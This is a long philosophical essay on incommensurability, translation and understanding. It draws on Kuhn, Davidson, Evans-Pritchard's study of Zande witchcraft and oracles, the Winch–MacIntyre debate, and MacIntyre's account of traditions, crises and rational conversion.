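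*Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* (Sankey 1991) argues that people can understand a language without being able to translate it into their own. Translation requires one language to be able to express exactly what the other's sentences mean, whereas understanding is a relation between a speaker and a language. Speakers may therefore be able to learn a language that their own lacks the means to translate. Children learn their first language without translating it, and people with native command of two languages understand each without translating it into the other. These cases do not prove that any theory is untranslatable, since someone fluent in French and English can translate most of what they hear. But Sankey only has to show that understanding without translation is possible, because he is answering Putnam's charge that incommensurability is incoherent.

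Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, asked how anyone could recognise an untranslatable language as a language at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To treat an activity as speech, observers must credit the speaker with many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions.
2. They cannot credit anyone with such beliefs and intentions unless they can translate the speaker's words into their own.
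3. So they can never have good evidence that something is a language and that they cannot translate it.

Davidson admitted that the argument would remain obscure until someone explained how translating words relates to attributing beliefs. Bilinguals are a problem for the second premise, since they can grasp what a speaker believes in the speaker's own terms. The argument also concerns languages of which no significant part can be translated, but the phlogiston chemists wrote in ordinary European languages, and most of what they wrote is easy to translate.

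Another of Davidson's ideas, the principle of charity, is also a problem for Kuhn's claim that translation fails locally. Interpreters have to work out what speakers mean and what they believe at the same time, so they start by assuming that most of those beliefs are true. If they do this by matching the speakers' sentences with sentences they accept themselves, interpretation is a kind of translation, and nobody can understand a theory without translating it. Sankey replies that learners can assume a statement is true without finding an equivalent for it. He also thinks this is a bad assumption to make about scientific theories, since so many past theories have turned out to be false. Learners do better to assume that a scientist's beliefs are coherent and were reasonable given the evidence of the time. Kuhn made roughly this assumption when he refused to dismiss Aristotle as a dreadful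 physicist.

Peter Achinstein, a philosopher of science, objected in 1968 that if a new theory were incommensurable with what students already knew, nobody could explain it to them in familiar words. Students would have to watch scientists at work and pick up the meanings as infants do. But teachers do explain at least some new terms in familiar words, so theories are not incommensurable in this sense. Sankey answers that rival theories differ only in special vocabularies within a natural language that both sides share. Teachers can define some new terms in that language, and those terms are translatable. Other terms may have no equivalent outside the theory, and students have to learn them in use.

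Kuhn's account of physics teaching in *Dubbing and Redubbing* shows how familiar words can help teach terms of this second sort. The teacher describes a situation in words the students know, inserting the new term here and there. Kuhn remembered a lecturer who slid a block of ice across a sheet of glass to show something close to motion without force. The demonstration helped him give up the intuition that a thrown stone needs a force but a falling one does not. Achinstein was right about how people teach theories, but a teacher can explain a new term in familiar words without supplying a synonym for it.

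A last objection starts from the strong form of the principle of effability, which holds that people can express any thought in any natural language. Anyone who understands a foreign statement can think what it means, so they can also express it in their own language, which makes the statement translatable. Sankey points out that this conclusion does not follow from the weaker principle that *some* language can express each thought. He is willing to grant the strong form if languages may borrow words without limit, as English borrowed "phlogiston". But the principle then means little more than that English can express anything once it has the words.

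A theory cannot borrow words as freely as English can. Modern chemists cannot add "phlogiston" to their theory as the name of a substance, because according to that theory it doesn't exist. On Sankey's account, then, translation fails between the special vocabularies of the two theories, although English can contain both.

### In which language can a bilingual compare the theories?

Kuhn said in 1984 that two such cultures have no lingua franca, so people have to use one language or the other, or wait for a mixed language to develop. Davidson thought that talk of different points of view makes sense only if there is a common coordinate system on which to plot them. If both were right, a bilingual could understand two theories but have no common framework in which to compare them.

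Sankey suggests comparing the two theories in the natural language that surrounds both, using it as a metalanguage, a language for talking about other languages. For example, we can explain Ptolemy's word "planet" in English. Such an explanation mentions the foreign term, as if in quotation marks, rather than using it, as Khalidi says of Carey's explanations of children's words. This keeps the old terms apart from the new, as Kuhn required. The bilingual therefore does not need a third language into which both theories can be translated.

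The comparison is still not neutral, because modern chemists who say that "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen are relying on modern chemistry. Priestley could have said, just as confidently, that Lavoisier's "oxygen" referred to dephlogisticated air. The two sides make more progress with statements they understand in the same way. Kuhn noted in 1969 that a new school can usually produce a few results that both groups can describe but its rival cannot yet explain. One candidate is the finding that metals gain weight when heated, which both sides could measure with a balance. In 1990 he added that people making such comparisons leave shared beliefs in place and judge which of two bodies of belief is better for doing what scientists do.

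### Translation by people who already understand

Some recent readers think Kuhn's first advice was better than it looks. Levine (2024), in *Kuhn on Translation*, argues that people have misunderstood the metaphor of scientists as translators and neglected its potential. On Levine's reading, translators must create meaning rather than transfer it, and a scientist who becomes a translator faces a comparable challenge. This fits Kuhn's later comparison of scientific with literary translation in *Dubbing and Redubbing*. In both, translators keep meeting sentences they can't translate without losing something, and they have to decide what is most important to preserve.

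Kindi argues that incommensurability never made translation impossible. In Kindi's view, Kuhn's critics assumed that translators carry fixed content from one language into another, and therefore that they cannot translate between theories that share no such content. Kuhn, under Wittgenstein's influence, thought of a concept as an open-ended series of uses. On this view, translators do what speakers do when they apply a familiar word to a new case. Kindi borrows Wittgenstein's example of translating a joke, where the task is to find a joke in the other language that can replace it. Translators can do this, but they have no systematic method for it.

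The disagreement with the later Kuhn is smaller than it sounds, since he denied only that translation could be exact and follow a manual. Kindi too thinks that translators must first be fluent in both languages, then choose sensitively and take responsibility for their choices. These requirements give an outsider little help in telling a good translation from a bad one. A translator of Aristotle's physics can consult other scholars but no Aristotelians, whereas someone restating a living opponent's view can ask the opponent whether the restatement is right.

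## Understanding the Azande: anthropologists and philosophers on an alien system of belief

E. E. Evans-Pritchard (1902–1973), a British anthropologist, spent about twenty months in the late 1920s among the Azande, who live where the basins of the Nile and the Congo meet. In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937) he described beliefs that he had learned to use with ease but thought false. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether he was entitled both to use these beliefs and to judge them false.

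### Why the granary fell on these people

*The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events*, a chapter of Evans-Pritchard's 1937 book, describes how the Azande explain the collapse of an old granary onto people sitting under it. They know that termites ate through the supports and that the people had gone there for the shade. A European can explain both facts but not why the granary fell while those people were under it, and calls that a coincidence. The Azande attribute it to witchcraft, a power to harm others that they believe some people carry in their bodies.

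The Azande call witchcraft the "second spear". Zande hunters divide the meat between the first and second men to spear an animal, and they hold that both killed it. When an elephant kills a man, the Azande regard the elephant as the first spear and witchcraft as the second.

Evans-Pritchard tested his understanding by arguing with the Azande. A boy had knocked his foot against a tree stump, the cut had festered, and he blamed witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard told him that he had been careless and that the stump had grown there naturally. The boy agreed about the stump. But he said he had been watching for stumps, as every Zande does, and would have seen this one if a witch had not interfered. He added that most cuts close quickly, and this one had stayed open.

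Someone who knew only that the Azande blame misfortune on witchcraft would often wrongly predict what they say. When a man blamed witchcraft for a lie he had told Evans-Pritchard, everyone present laughed at him. Nobody blames a witch if a pot cracks because the potter left a pebble in the clay. The explanation also depends on who is speaking. A potter whose work breaks in the fire will say it was witchcraft, while his neighbours may suspect bad workmanship. When a very old man dies, people outside the family put it down to age, but they don't say so in front of his relatives, who blame a witch. Saying that witchcraft killed a man whom the king had executed would be treason.

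Evans-Pritchard wrote that after a while he applied notions of witchcraft as spontaneously as the Azande did, in situations where those notions were relevant, which comes close to fluency. This is his own assessment, but his record of who may say what, and when, is good evidence for it, because nobody could have worked out those rules from a statement of the doctrine.

### Putting a question to the poison

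A Zande who falls ill suspects the people he is on bad terms with and consults an oracle to find out which of them is responsible. The poison oracle has the highest authority. According to the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle*, a catalogue entry for one of Evans-Pritchard's photographs, the poison, *benge*, resembles strychnine and comes from the root of a creeper. In another photograph, which the museum dates to 1927, an operator named Bandutua sits on the ground, holds a fowl by the beak and pours in the liquid while the questioner speaks to the poison. Azande consulted the oracle away from their homes, for secrecy and to avoid witchcraft and pollution.

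The questioner might ask the poison to kill the fowl if a certain neighbour is the witch, and to spare it if not. A second fowl then receives the poison with the terms reversed, so it should live if the neighbour is the witch. Azande accept the verdict only if one fowl dies and the other survives.

The second test is a check, though not on whether the neighbour is guilty. Suppose that a dose kills a fowl with probability p, whatever anyone has asked. "Yes" requires the first fowl to die and the second to live, and "no" requires the opposite:

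P(yes) = p(1 − p), and P(no) = (1 − p)p.

The two valid results, a death followed by a survival and a survival followed by a death, are equally likely however strong the poison is, so valid verdicts would be "yes" half the time. In 1951 the mathematician John von Neumann recommended the same procedure for getting fair results from a biased coin. The second test rules out a batch of poison that kills every fowl or none, but a verdict that passes may still be due to chance.

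Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of the oracle poison, *benge*, for his household and neighbours, ran his affairs by its verdicts, and found this as satisfactory as any other way he knew. His satisfaction is weaker support for the oracle than it sounds, because many household decisions, such as which day to set out on a journey, have no clearly right answer and mainly need an outcome that everyone accepts. Tossing a coin would work as well if people trusted it as much as the Azande trusted *benge*.

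Evans-Pritchard did not take his success as evidence for witches, who, he wrote, "clearly cannot exist" as the Azande conceive them. *Evans-Pritchard and the Witch*, a blog post by Beach Combing (2017), reprints his account of seeing what a Zande would have called witchcraft. On a walk around midnight, he noticed a bright light moving behind his servants' huts towards Tupoi's homestead. An old relative of Tupoi's died there the next morning, which for the Azande explained the light. Evans-Pritchard never found out what it was, but guessed that someone had gone out with a handful of burning grass. Yet he introduced the story by saying that he had only once seen witchcraft on its path. Like Kuhn's bilingual, he could describe the event in either language and knew which one he was using.

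### How the beliefs survive their failures

The oracle sometimes gives contradictory answers to the same question. Evans-Pritchard listed eight explanations the Azande had ready for this, such as that someone had gathered the wrong kind of creeper or broken a taboo. He also asked what would happen if they didn't address the poison before giving it to a fowl. They did not know or care, and thought only a European would waste good poison that way. If the fowl died, they thought, that would merely show that the poison was bad.

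The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that all comprehensive systems of belief protect themselves in the same ways. Polanyi (1952), in *The Stability Of Beliefs*, described three of them:

- *Circularity.* Believers answer each objection by relying on other beliefs that nobody is questioning at the moment, much as a dictionary explains a doubtful word by means of other words.
- *A reserve of extra explanations*, like the eight for the oracle. Polanyi called this reserve "epicyclical", after the small circles that astronomers added to planetary orbits to make them fit observations.
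- *Suppressed nucleation.* A new idea needs many supporting instances, but people dismiss each instance as it comes up, because they lack the idea that would make it significant.

Polanyi found the same habits among chemists. Svante Arrhenius had proposed that salts and acids split into charged particles in water, in proportions that obey a certain law. From the start, measurements contradicted the law for common salt and other strong electrolytes. For more than thirty years, textbooks tabulated the discrepancies as "anomalies", and chemists kept the law. H. B. Baker, who sometimes dried his samples for three years, reported that extremely dry substances stop reacting. Nobody refuted his experiments, but once the effect no longer fit their theories, chemists stopped believing in it and forgot his work.

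So an outsider can learn little about whether a framework is true from the fact that it withstands objections. But Polanyi passes over a difference between the Azande and the chemists in the Arrhenius example. The chemists had published the measurements that conflicted with the law, so evidence was already available when someone worked out a better theory of strong electrolytes. The Azande kept no such record of their oracles' mistakes. Polanyi believed that scientists are more often right than the Azande about which facts to ignore, but he insisted that he was affirming a belief, since no study of how other people hold their beliefs could establish it.

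### One witch and his clan

The Azande think that witchcraft is a physical substance, which they used to look for near the liver in autopsies. A male witch passes it to all his sons, and a female witch to all her daughters. Evans-Pritchard saw a problem here, which is easiest to follow in the male line:

1. A man has witchcraft if, and only if, his father had it.
2. The men of a clan all descend from one founder through their fathers.
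3. So if one man has it, the founder had it, and so does every man in the clan.

By the same reasoning, one autopsy that finds no witchcraft clears the whole clan. If autopsies have found witchcraft in one man of a clan and none in another, every man in the clan both is and is not a witch. Evans-Pritchard put this argument to Azande, who could follow it but did not accept the conclusion. In practice they suspect only a witch's close relatives on the father's side.

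The Azande could avoid this conclusion in several ways. The relatives of a proven witch could say that he was a bastard, and so not a member of their clan. A man might also carry witchcraft that stays "cool" all his life and harms nobody. Most importantly, the question of whether a man was a witch hardly ever came up. In a short earlier paper, *Witchcraft*, Evans-Pritchard (1935) reported that nobody asks an oracle whether a man is a witch, only whether his witchcraft is making someone ill now.

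In that paper he called the belief "perfectly coherent" and said that arguing against it was useless. Two years later he wrote that the Azande do not perceive the contradiction as Europeans do, because they have no theoretical interest in the subject. Philosophers have attached more importance to the contradiction. *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande* (2011) describes how they thought they had to choose between saying that logic varies from one culture to another and calling the Azande irrational. The excuse about bastards suggests that they need not choose. People who make that excuse have seen that the inference depends on descent through fathers, and they reject it at that step, as a European logician would if he were defending his own family.

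### Winch's objection

The British philosopher Peter Winch (1926–1997), a follower of Wittgenstein, thought that Evans-Pritchard had understood the Azande better than most but had gone wrong when he judged them. He made two objections in *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964).

Evans-Pritchard allowed that the Azande reason well from their premises, but said that scientific notions agree with reality and mystical ones do not. *Evans-Pritchard's mistake* (2014), a close reading of Winch's essay, points out that Winch objected to the idea that someone can stand outside both ways of thinking and compare them with reality, not simply to Evans-Pritchard's disagreement with the Azande. On his view, people learn what counts as real within a way of speaking. In the Bible, for instance, Job loses sight of the reality of God, but he has not made a mistake that an experiment could correct.

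The other objection concerns consistency. Lukes's *Synopsis of Winch* quotes Winch as saying that the European misunderstands by pressing Zande thought "where it would not naturally go". Winch compared this to Wittgenstein's example of a game that whoever starts can always win by a simple trick. Once the players notice the trick, the game loses its point. The Azande kept their beliefs after Evans-Pritchard showed them the contradiction, and Winch concluded that they had never been trying to build a consistent theory of witchcraft.

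Winch said that to study another way of life seriously, people have to extend their own concepts and not just fit the other way of life into them. He tried this with Zande rites for the crops. He suggested that the rites, which a European assumes are a bad technique for getting a good harvest, also express an attitude to the possibility that the harvest will fail. Christians express a similar attitude when they pray for something and add "if it be Thy will".

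This suggestion fits the evidence poorly. Lerner, in *Understanding A (Secular) Primitive Society* (2006), criticises scholars who cannot recognise that people like the Azande may have secular concerns, and Evans-Pritchard's observations support the criticism. A Zande whose hunting goes badly is annoyed, as he would be at any dirty trick, rather than awestruck. If the season is over, he does nothing because finding the witch would be pointless, but at the height of the season he may look for the witch to get a good bag.

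### Does understanding require criticism?

Winch wrote the second half of his essay against Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish philosopher who later developed a theory of how rival traditions can argue with each other. Sharrock's *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality* treats the Azande case mainly as part of their dispute.

In a 1964 essay, MacIntyre discussed the Zande belief that certain rites, properly performed, promote the common welfare. If things go badly, the Azande conclude that someone at the rites had evil thoughts. Someone always might have had them, so no disaster counts against the rites. MacIntyre said that people could hold such a belief rationally only if they had no science or technology to teach them what it means for a procedure to work. Anyone who says this is already judging the belief by scientific standards. He also thought that observers sometimes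 have to recognise a practice as incoherent before they can understand it, because only then will they ask how the people who follow it live with the incoherence.

Winch replied that MacIntyre had assumed, rather than shown, that the rites are a means of production to be judged by their results. The Azande also have practical techniques, and they don't confuse hoeing with magic. But they do look to magic for results, which weakens Winch's reply, because a critic can then ask, without applying a foreign standard, whether magic produces them.

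Zande vengeance supports MacIntyre's other point. When a man dies, his relatives make magic to kill the witch responsible, wait until someone in the neighbourhood dies, and ask the oracle whether that person was the witch. But that person's relatives also blame a witch, and make magic too. So one family sees the death as a just punishment and the other sees it as murder. Zeitlyn, in *Spiders In and Out of Court*, notes that only the princes and the king hear both verdicts, and they do not discuss them. An observer who refused to see a contradiction here would have no reason to ask who knows what. Evans-Pritchard met a few Azande who had realised that the system was a sham, so the contradiction was not visible only to Europeans. The secrecy may have had other purposes, but Winch's view that such contradictions don't matter to the Azande looks less plausible here than it does for the inheritance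 of witchcraft.

Mounce (1973), in an article also called *Understanding a Primitive Society*, had a more general worry about the argument, made by some philosophers, that outsiders cannot criticise religion because it is a "language game", Wittgenstein's term for a practice with its own rules for using words. Mounce came to doubt that Wittgenstein would have accepted this use of his idea, or should have. Winch did say that beliefs must be checked against something independent of what anyone thinks, but he left it unclear what could show that a whole practice had failed this check.

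Robin Horton, an anthropologist with scientific training who worked in Nigeria, rejected the contrast between magic and explanation. In "African Traditional Thought and Western Science" (1967), he argued that African thinkers use spirits as physicists use atoms, as unseen things that connect events which common sense leaves unconnected. He thought the main difference was that members of traditional cultures knew of no alternative to their theories. Winch had in effect already answered this by arguing that what an oracle tells the Azande is not a hypothesis, because they do not treat it as one.

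Evans-Pritchard's account of the granary fits Horton's view, because witchcraft does connect the termites with the people in the shade, but his account of Zande theory does not fit it. When he asked how witchcraft kills, people hesitated and sent him to older men or witch-doctors, who knew hardly more. The Azande had much less to say about how witchcraft works than about what to do when it strikes.

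### Learning what to do

Kuhn's bilingual learns to use words, but fieldworkers also have to learn what people do with a belief. Among the Azande, this was often the only way to learn the belief itself. Evans-Pritchard found it useless to ask them what they thought about witchcraft, because the subject was too vague and too vast for them. He wrote that their ideas are "imprisoned in action". He had to draw the principles from dozens of cases, including many in which people did not blame a witch.

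An English person accused of witchcraft would probably deny it or demand proof. A Zande who hears that an oracle has named him says that he is very sorry and had no idea, then blows some water from his mouth as a sign of goodwill, which settles the matter. Someone who knew every Zande word for witchcraft but not this custom could still start a quarrel where only a small courtesy was expected.

Tresch's *On Going Native* connects this kind of learning to Kuhn's account of how scientists learn a paradigm from examples. Tresch reads that account as a theory of acculturation, like those of cultural anthropologists, and finds in it a problem he calls the paradox of objective relativism. Roughly, Kuhn's historian describes how each community's view of the world depends on its paradigm, yet offers this description as objective. Tresch draws on Kuhn's own writings to propose a solution for people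 who study living communities, which is to do fieldwork and "go native".

Evans-Pritchard shared Azande life only in part. In *The Nuer* (1940) he recalled that the Azande had treated him as a superior and made him live outside their community, whereas the Nuer, a people he studied later, treated him as an equal. He had his servant Kamanga train as a witch-doctor and report back, rather than training himself. He ran no great risk if an oracle named him, and he could always leave.

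Even so, living by the oracle affected what he believed. He admitted in 1937 that he, too, used to react to misfortunes in the idiom of witchcraft, and that it often took an effort to stop. In reminiscences from the 1970s he went further, saying that a person who has to act as though he believed ends up believing, or half-believing, as he acts. In those months he had talked about witches every day with people who took them for granted, and had planned his days by a poison that was supposed to expose them, but he had found no new evidence that witches existed.

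## MacIntyre on learning a rival tradition and on rational conversion

Evans-Pritchard came to half-believe in witches by acting as though he did, without gaining any new reason to believe in them. Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025), who had argued with Winch about the Azande, later worked out when such a change of framework would be rational. He thought people have good reason to convert when their own framework has failed by its own standards and a rival can solve the problem and explain the failure. To find out whether a rival can do this, some people within the failing framework first have to learn the rival's language as natives do.

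MacIntyre himself changed frameworks more than once. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he began his career as a Marxist and a Protestant, then wrote as an atheist through the 1960s and 1970s. From 1984 he called himself a Thomist, a follower of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas.

### Epistemological crises

MacIntyre (2006), in *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science*, an essay first published in 1977, starts with everyday examples. A company suddenly fires a man who believed his employers valued him. Someone falls out of love and cannot understand how they could have been so wrong about the other person. Evidence that seemed to support one interpretation turns out to fit a rival one just as well. These people lose a belief and also doubt their ability to judge what others think and feel. MacIntyre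 calls this an epistemological crisis.

Knowing several frameworks can make such a crisis worse. MacIntyre's example was Hamlet, who comes home from Wittenberg with too many ways of interpreting events at Elsinore. He could see them as a revenge saga or as a power struggle of the kind Machiavelli described. What counts as evidence depends on which interpretation he chooses, and he does not know how to choose.

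Trenery (2014), in *Alasdair MacIntyre, George Lindbeck and the Nature of Tradition*, quotes MacIntyre as saying that to get out of a crisis, a person needs a new story that explains both how the old beliefs could have made sense and how they could have been so misleading. Suppose the man learns that his company had been looking for a buyer, and that his managers had praised everyone to stop them from leaving. This explains both why he felt secure and why he lost his job. If he concluded only that nobody had ever valued him, he still could not explain the praise.

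Even in a crisis, people keep most of their beliefs. The man who lost his job doubts his managers' sincerity, but he still knows what the words in his dismissal letter mean. Ramos notes in *Tradition as "Bearer of Reason" in Alasdair MacIntyre's Moral Inquiry* that MacIntyre accused Descartes of attempting a "contextless doubt", with no background of well-founded beliefs.

### How a tradition fails

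MacIntyre thought that whole communities could have such crises. He defined a tradition of enquiry as an argument extended through time, in which people keep redefining their fundamental agreements. Early (2001) explains in *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* that they argue with outsiders who reject those agreements, and with each other about what the agreements mean.

A tradition begins with texts and authorities that a community does not question. Then its members notice a difficulty, such as two passages that conflict or a foreign idea they cannot answer, and they revise their beliefs to deal with it. The revised beliefs are better than the old ones because they can deal with that difficulty, though they may not be able to deal with the next. MacIntyre thought nobody could do better, because no first principles are both substantial enough to start an enquiry and acceptable to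 every rational person. Standards of argument develop in the same way, so he spoke of "rationalities rather than rationality".

A tradition is in crisis when its members stop making progress by their own standards. Rival answers to central questions multiply, and the methods that used to settle such disputes no longer do so. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre set three conditions for a successful way out:

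1. It solves the problems that the tradition could not solve.
2. It explains why the tradition could not solve them.
3. It preserves some continuity with the tradition's earlier beliefs.

Early points out that a solution from a rival tradition can meet the first two conditions but not the third. If members of the failing tradition find such a solution, the rival has defeated their tradition, and they can recognise this without first adopting the rival's standards.

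MacIntyre partly intended this as a correction to Kuhn, who had described a scientific revolution as rebuilding a field from new fundamentals. According to Trenery, MacIntyre replied that scientists carry over their ideals of knowledge and a sense of what progress would be. They can therefore tell one story that covers both the old paradigm and the new, and he thought this made the change rational.

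### A second first language

MacIntyre distinguished knowing a language merely as a second language from knowing it as a "second first language". Cooper (2015), in *MacIntyre’s Theory of Translation and Enquiry*, illustrates merely second-language knowledge with a traveller who wants a taxi from the station to a hotel. The traveller can manage with a phrasebook because his purpose limits how much he has to understand. But anything in the speakers' lives may matter to understanding a joke or a poem. To understand those, an adult has to acquire a second first language, learning it as a child learns its first, without matching its sentences to sentences in another.

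MacIntyre thought the sign of competence in a language was the ability to "go on and go further". A competent speaker who knows one use of an expression can recognise a different use and then invent a third, whereas even a huge phrasebook contains only uses that someone has already recorded. Mars Hill Audio's *How the Enlightenment blinded us* reprints a passage in which he says that understanding another tradition means trying to supply the kind of account an adherent would give.

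MacIntyre's example of what a phrasebook leaves out is a city in the north of Ireland with two names. RootsIreland's *County Derry or Londonderry?* reports the tradition that Saint Columcille founded a church there in 546, in an oak wood, or *doire*. In 1613 James I granted a charter to a settlement that the city of London had funded. Joyce's *Londonderry* (1923) says that people had called the place Derry-Columcille since the tenth or eleventh century and that the charter imposed the name Londonderry. MacIntyre argued that each name belongs to a community and expresses its view of the city's history and of who has a right to the city. He concluded that English speakers can translate *Doire Columcille* only by keeping the Irish name and adding an explanation.

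A phrasebook that equates the two names gets the reference right, since a letter will reach the same city under either. But it leaves out that someone who says *Doire Columcille* may well regard the charter as an intrusion on a thousand years of history. The example shows less about the limits of understanding, because a short explanation in English conveys most of what the phrasebook omits. Members of the two communities can also know each other's version perfectly well and still use different names.

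### Why the first converts have to be fluent

When members of one tradition are stuck on a problem and hear that a rival has solved it, MacIntyre says that each side begins by restating the other's claims in its own terms and explaining what is wrong with them. Someone who knows the rival's language only from a phrasebook cannot get further than this. If the solution depends on a concept that his own tradition lacks, his translation of it will be false or absurd, just as "planets travel around the sun" is absurd in Ptolemy's vocabulary. He therefore cannot judge whether the solution works.

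Judging whether the rival tradition can explain the home tradition's failure is even harder. The person judging has to understand the rival's concepts, because the explanation uses them, and know his own tradition well enough to tell whether the explanation describes it or a caricature of it. MacIntyre thought this took a rare gift of empathy as well as intelligence, because people have to see themselves from an alien point of view.

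For MacIntyre, fluency is therefore a condition of rational conversion. In 1962 Kuhn had put conversion before full communication. Fluency is needed more for judging a rival's explanation of why the old theory failed than for judging its solution to the problem, since rivals can sometimes test a solution in terms that both understand. A physicist who misunderstood Galileo's ideas could still time a ball rolling down a slope and find that Galileo had predicted the distances correctly. But he would not know why the old theory had failed, so he might reasonably expect it to catch up.

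### Galileo and the theory of impetus

One of MacIntyre's main examples was the defeat of late medieval physics. Medieval physicists kept Aristotle's view that a moving body needs something to move it, but replaced his account of thrown objects. In the fourteenth century, Jean Buridan of the University of Paris proposed that the thrower gives a stone an impetus, which lasts until air resistance and the stone's weight overcome it. He said that falling bodies speed up because their weight keeps adding impetus. But supporters of the theory disagreed about whether impetus also fades by itself, and none established by experiment how a falling body gathers speed.

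Galileo had worked with such ideas himself. In *De motu*, which he wrote around 1590 and never published, he argued that a falling stone speeds up only for a while, as the remains of an upward force fade, and then falls at a constant speed. Later he rolled balls down slopes and found that the distance grows with the square of the time:

d ∝ t²

If a ball covers one unit of distance in the first interval, it has covered n² units after n equal intervals. In the nth interval alone it covers

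n² − (n − 1)² = 2n − 1

units, which gives 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. The ball does not settle down to a constant speed.

This solved a problem that supporters of impetus recognised as their own. Explaining their failure took until 1687, when Newton published a theory in which steady motion in a straight line needs no cause. Supporters of impetus had been looking for one, so unsurprisingly they could not agree on whether impetus fades. Newton's theory also explains why their idea was plausible. Friction and air slow almost everything that moves on earth, so motion seems to use something up. Buridan's version did comparatively well because an impetus that lasts until something opposes it is rather like momentum.

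MacIntyre stressed that the new physics let physicists tell which anomalies had really counted against the earlier theories and which their predecessors had been right to ignore.

The example is less helpful on how people learn a rival's language. Galileo learned the old physics and then helped create the new one, rather than learning it from people who already used it. The full explanation of why the old theory failed also came 45 years after his death. Early mentions physicists who kept denying that impetus theory was in a crisis it could not survive, a position that was more reasonable in 1640 than it looks now.

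### Reasoned refusal

Early concludes that it is reasonable to continue working within a tradition until it has clearly failed by its own standards. So people who become fluent in a rival framework but find no crisis in their own tradition have no reason to convert, however natural the rival has come to feel. They can also refuse if there is a crisis but the rival does not solve the problem, or solves it without explaining why their own tradition could not. Having learned the rival's language, they can say which condition it fails to meet, rather than only that it seems wrong.

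By this standard, Evans-Pritchard was right to reject witchcraft. Witchcraft explained coincidences such as the granary's collapse, but Europeans did not regard these as an unsolved problem, so their framework had not failed by its own standards.

The Azande could refuse European science on the same grounds, because their oracle's contradictions caused them no crisis. MacIntyre might have called such a system degenerate, his word for a tradition whose defences prevent anyone from calling it into question. But Polanyi pointed out that scientists also protect their theories, and MacIntyre did not say how much protection is too much.

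### Who decides that a crisis is real?

On MacIntyre's view there is no neutral judge, so adherents have to decide for themselves whether and when to leave their tradition. Early says that there is no algorithm for this and that they have to use practical judgement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that much depends on whether they take the challenge seriously and are willing to consider a rival's answer.

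Adherents may also give up on their tradition too soon. Trenery raises the objection that adherents who have no answer today may find one later. MacIntyre can't easily deny this, since he spent decades reviving an Aristotelian ethics that he thought modern philosophers had wrongly abandoned. He could reply that a verdict, like those in science, may be reasonable on the evidence so far and still turn out to be wrong.

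The philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Early cites, suggested comparing what each side can say about the other. Newtonians can explain both the successes of impetus theory and the point at which it stopped making progress, but supporters of impetus theory cannot explain Newton's successes equally well. This asymmetry makes it rational to move from impetus theory to Newton's even if the standards both sides share cannot settle the dispute.

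Taylor's test is useful because people fluent in both traditions can apply it without first agreeing on how bad the crisis is. But it would be too easy to pass if any explanation of the other side's errors counted. Believers can attribute atheism to pride, and atheists can attribute belief to wishful thinking. Neither explanation identifies a problem that the other side has tried and failed to solve, whereas Newton's theory does this for impetus theory.

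### Can one person have two first languages?

MacIntyre thinks a person can be at home in two traditions that contradict each other, though one might doubt it. His chief example is Aquinas. In thirteenth-century Paris, theologians trained in the tradition of Augustine faced newly translated works of Aristotle that seemed to conflict with it. According to MacIntyre, Aquinas learned to think within both traditions and found ways to say in the terms of one what people could previously say only in the terms of the other.

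Cooper thinks people can inhabit several frameworks to different degrees, because frameworks belong to communities. He mentions the English one he grew up with, a Spanish one he later learned to take part in, and an ancient Greek one he inhabits much less certainly. He sees no sharp line between phrasebook knowledge and a second first language. This makes MacIntyre's requirement easier to meet but vaguer, since it is unclear how fluent people must be before anyone should trust their verdict on a rival.

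MacIntyre denied that people can try out traditions one after another. He thought that anyone who really adopts a tradition's standpoint accepts its view of what is true and must therefore reject its rivals. But learning a tradition's language from within does not require adopting its standpoint, and if it did, nobody could have two first languages. MacIntyre asked only that the learner be able to give the account an adherent would give, which a person can do without believing it, as Kuhn did with Aristotle.

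### Relativism or hidden neutral standards

MacIntyre argued that people can have good reason to prefer one tradition to another, even if all standards belong to traditions. He said that relativists who deny this assume every tradition can always justify itself by its own standards, and that crises show this assumption to be false. His argument works for traditions that fail, but it gives no reason to choose between two traditions that are both doing well by their own standards.

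Critics have also asked where the conditions for defeat come from. Seipel's *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (2015) describes their objection as a dilemma. Either the theory is inconsistent with MacIntyre's view of rationality, or it depends on the standards of his tradition and so does not answer the relativist. Seipel argues that the objection is mistaken.

One possible answer is that people who claim to have found the truth already have a reason to care about problems they cannot solve, so they do not need to take this concern from Thomists or a neutral authority. This answer means conceding that traditions of enquiry share a few standards, such as some respect for consistency, but these are too weak to decide between Buridan and Newton without a detailed history of what each could explain. The standards may not apply at all to people who are not trying to build a theory,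 and Winch saw the Azande as such people.

Cooper also worries that, although a paper MacIntyre published in 1985 shows how people could move rationally from one scheme to the next, it gives little reason to think that they are getting closer to the truth. His reason is that the paper mentions the things they are enquiring about only as some scheme describes them. In 1988 MacIntyre said more about the world, holding that a mind is adequate to its objects when the expectations it forms in dealing with them are not liable to disappointment. Galileo's early theory of falling bodies fails this test because it leads people to expect a ball to settle to a constant speed on a long, smooth slope, and they will be disappointed whatever language they speak.

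### Untranslatable for how long?

The philosopher John Haldane, who shared MacIntyre's sympathy for Aquinas, used Davidson's argument against conceptual schemes to criticise MacIntyre. On this argument, either an alien language is recognisably about the same things as ours, in which case the two are not incommensurable, or we have no grounds for thinking it means anything. Haldane also pointed out, as Putnam had about Kuhn, that MacIntyre wrote at length about concepts he considered untranslatable.

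MacIntyre answered that each language has its own standards for a good translation. A paraphrase may satisfy speakers of one language and strike speakers of the other as a distortion, so only someone who knows both can find out what is untranslatable. According to Early, people do this in two steps, first learning the rival language and then identifying the gaps. Cooper doubts that MacIntyre's answer is enough by itself, because the two sets of standards must have something in common for anyone to recognise both as standards of meaning.

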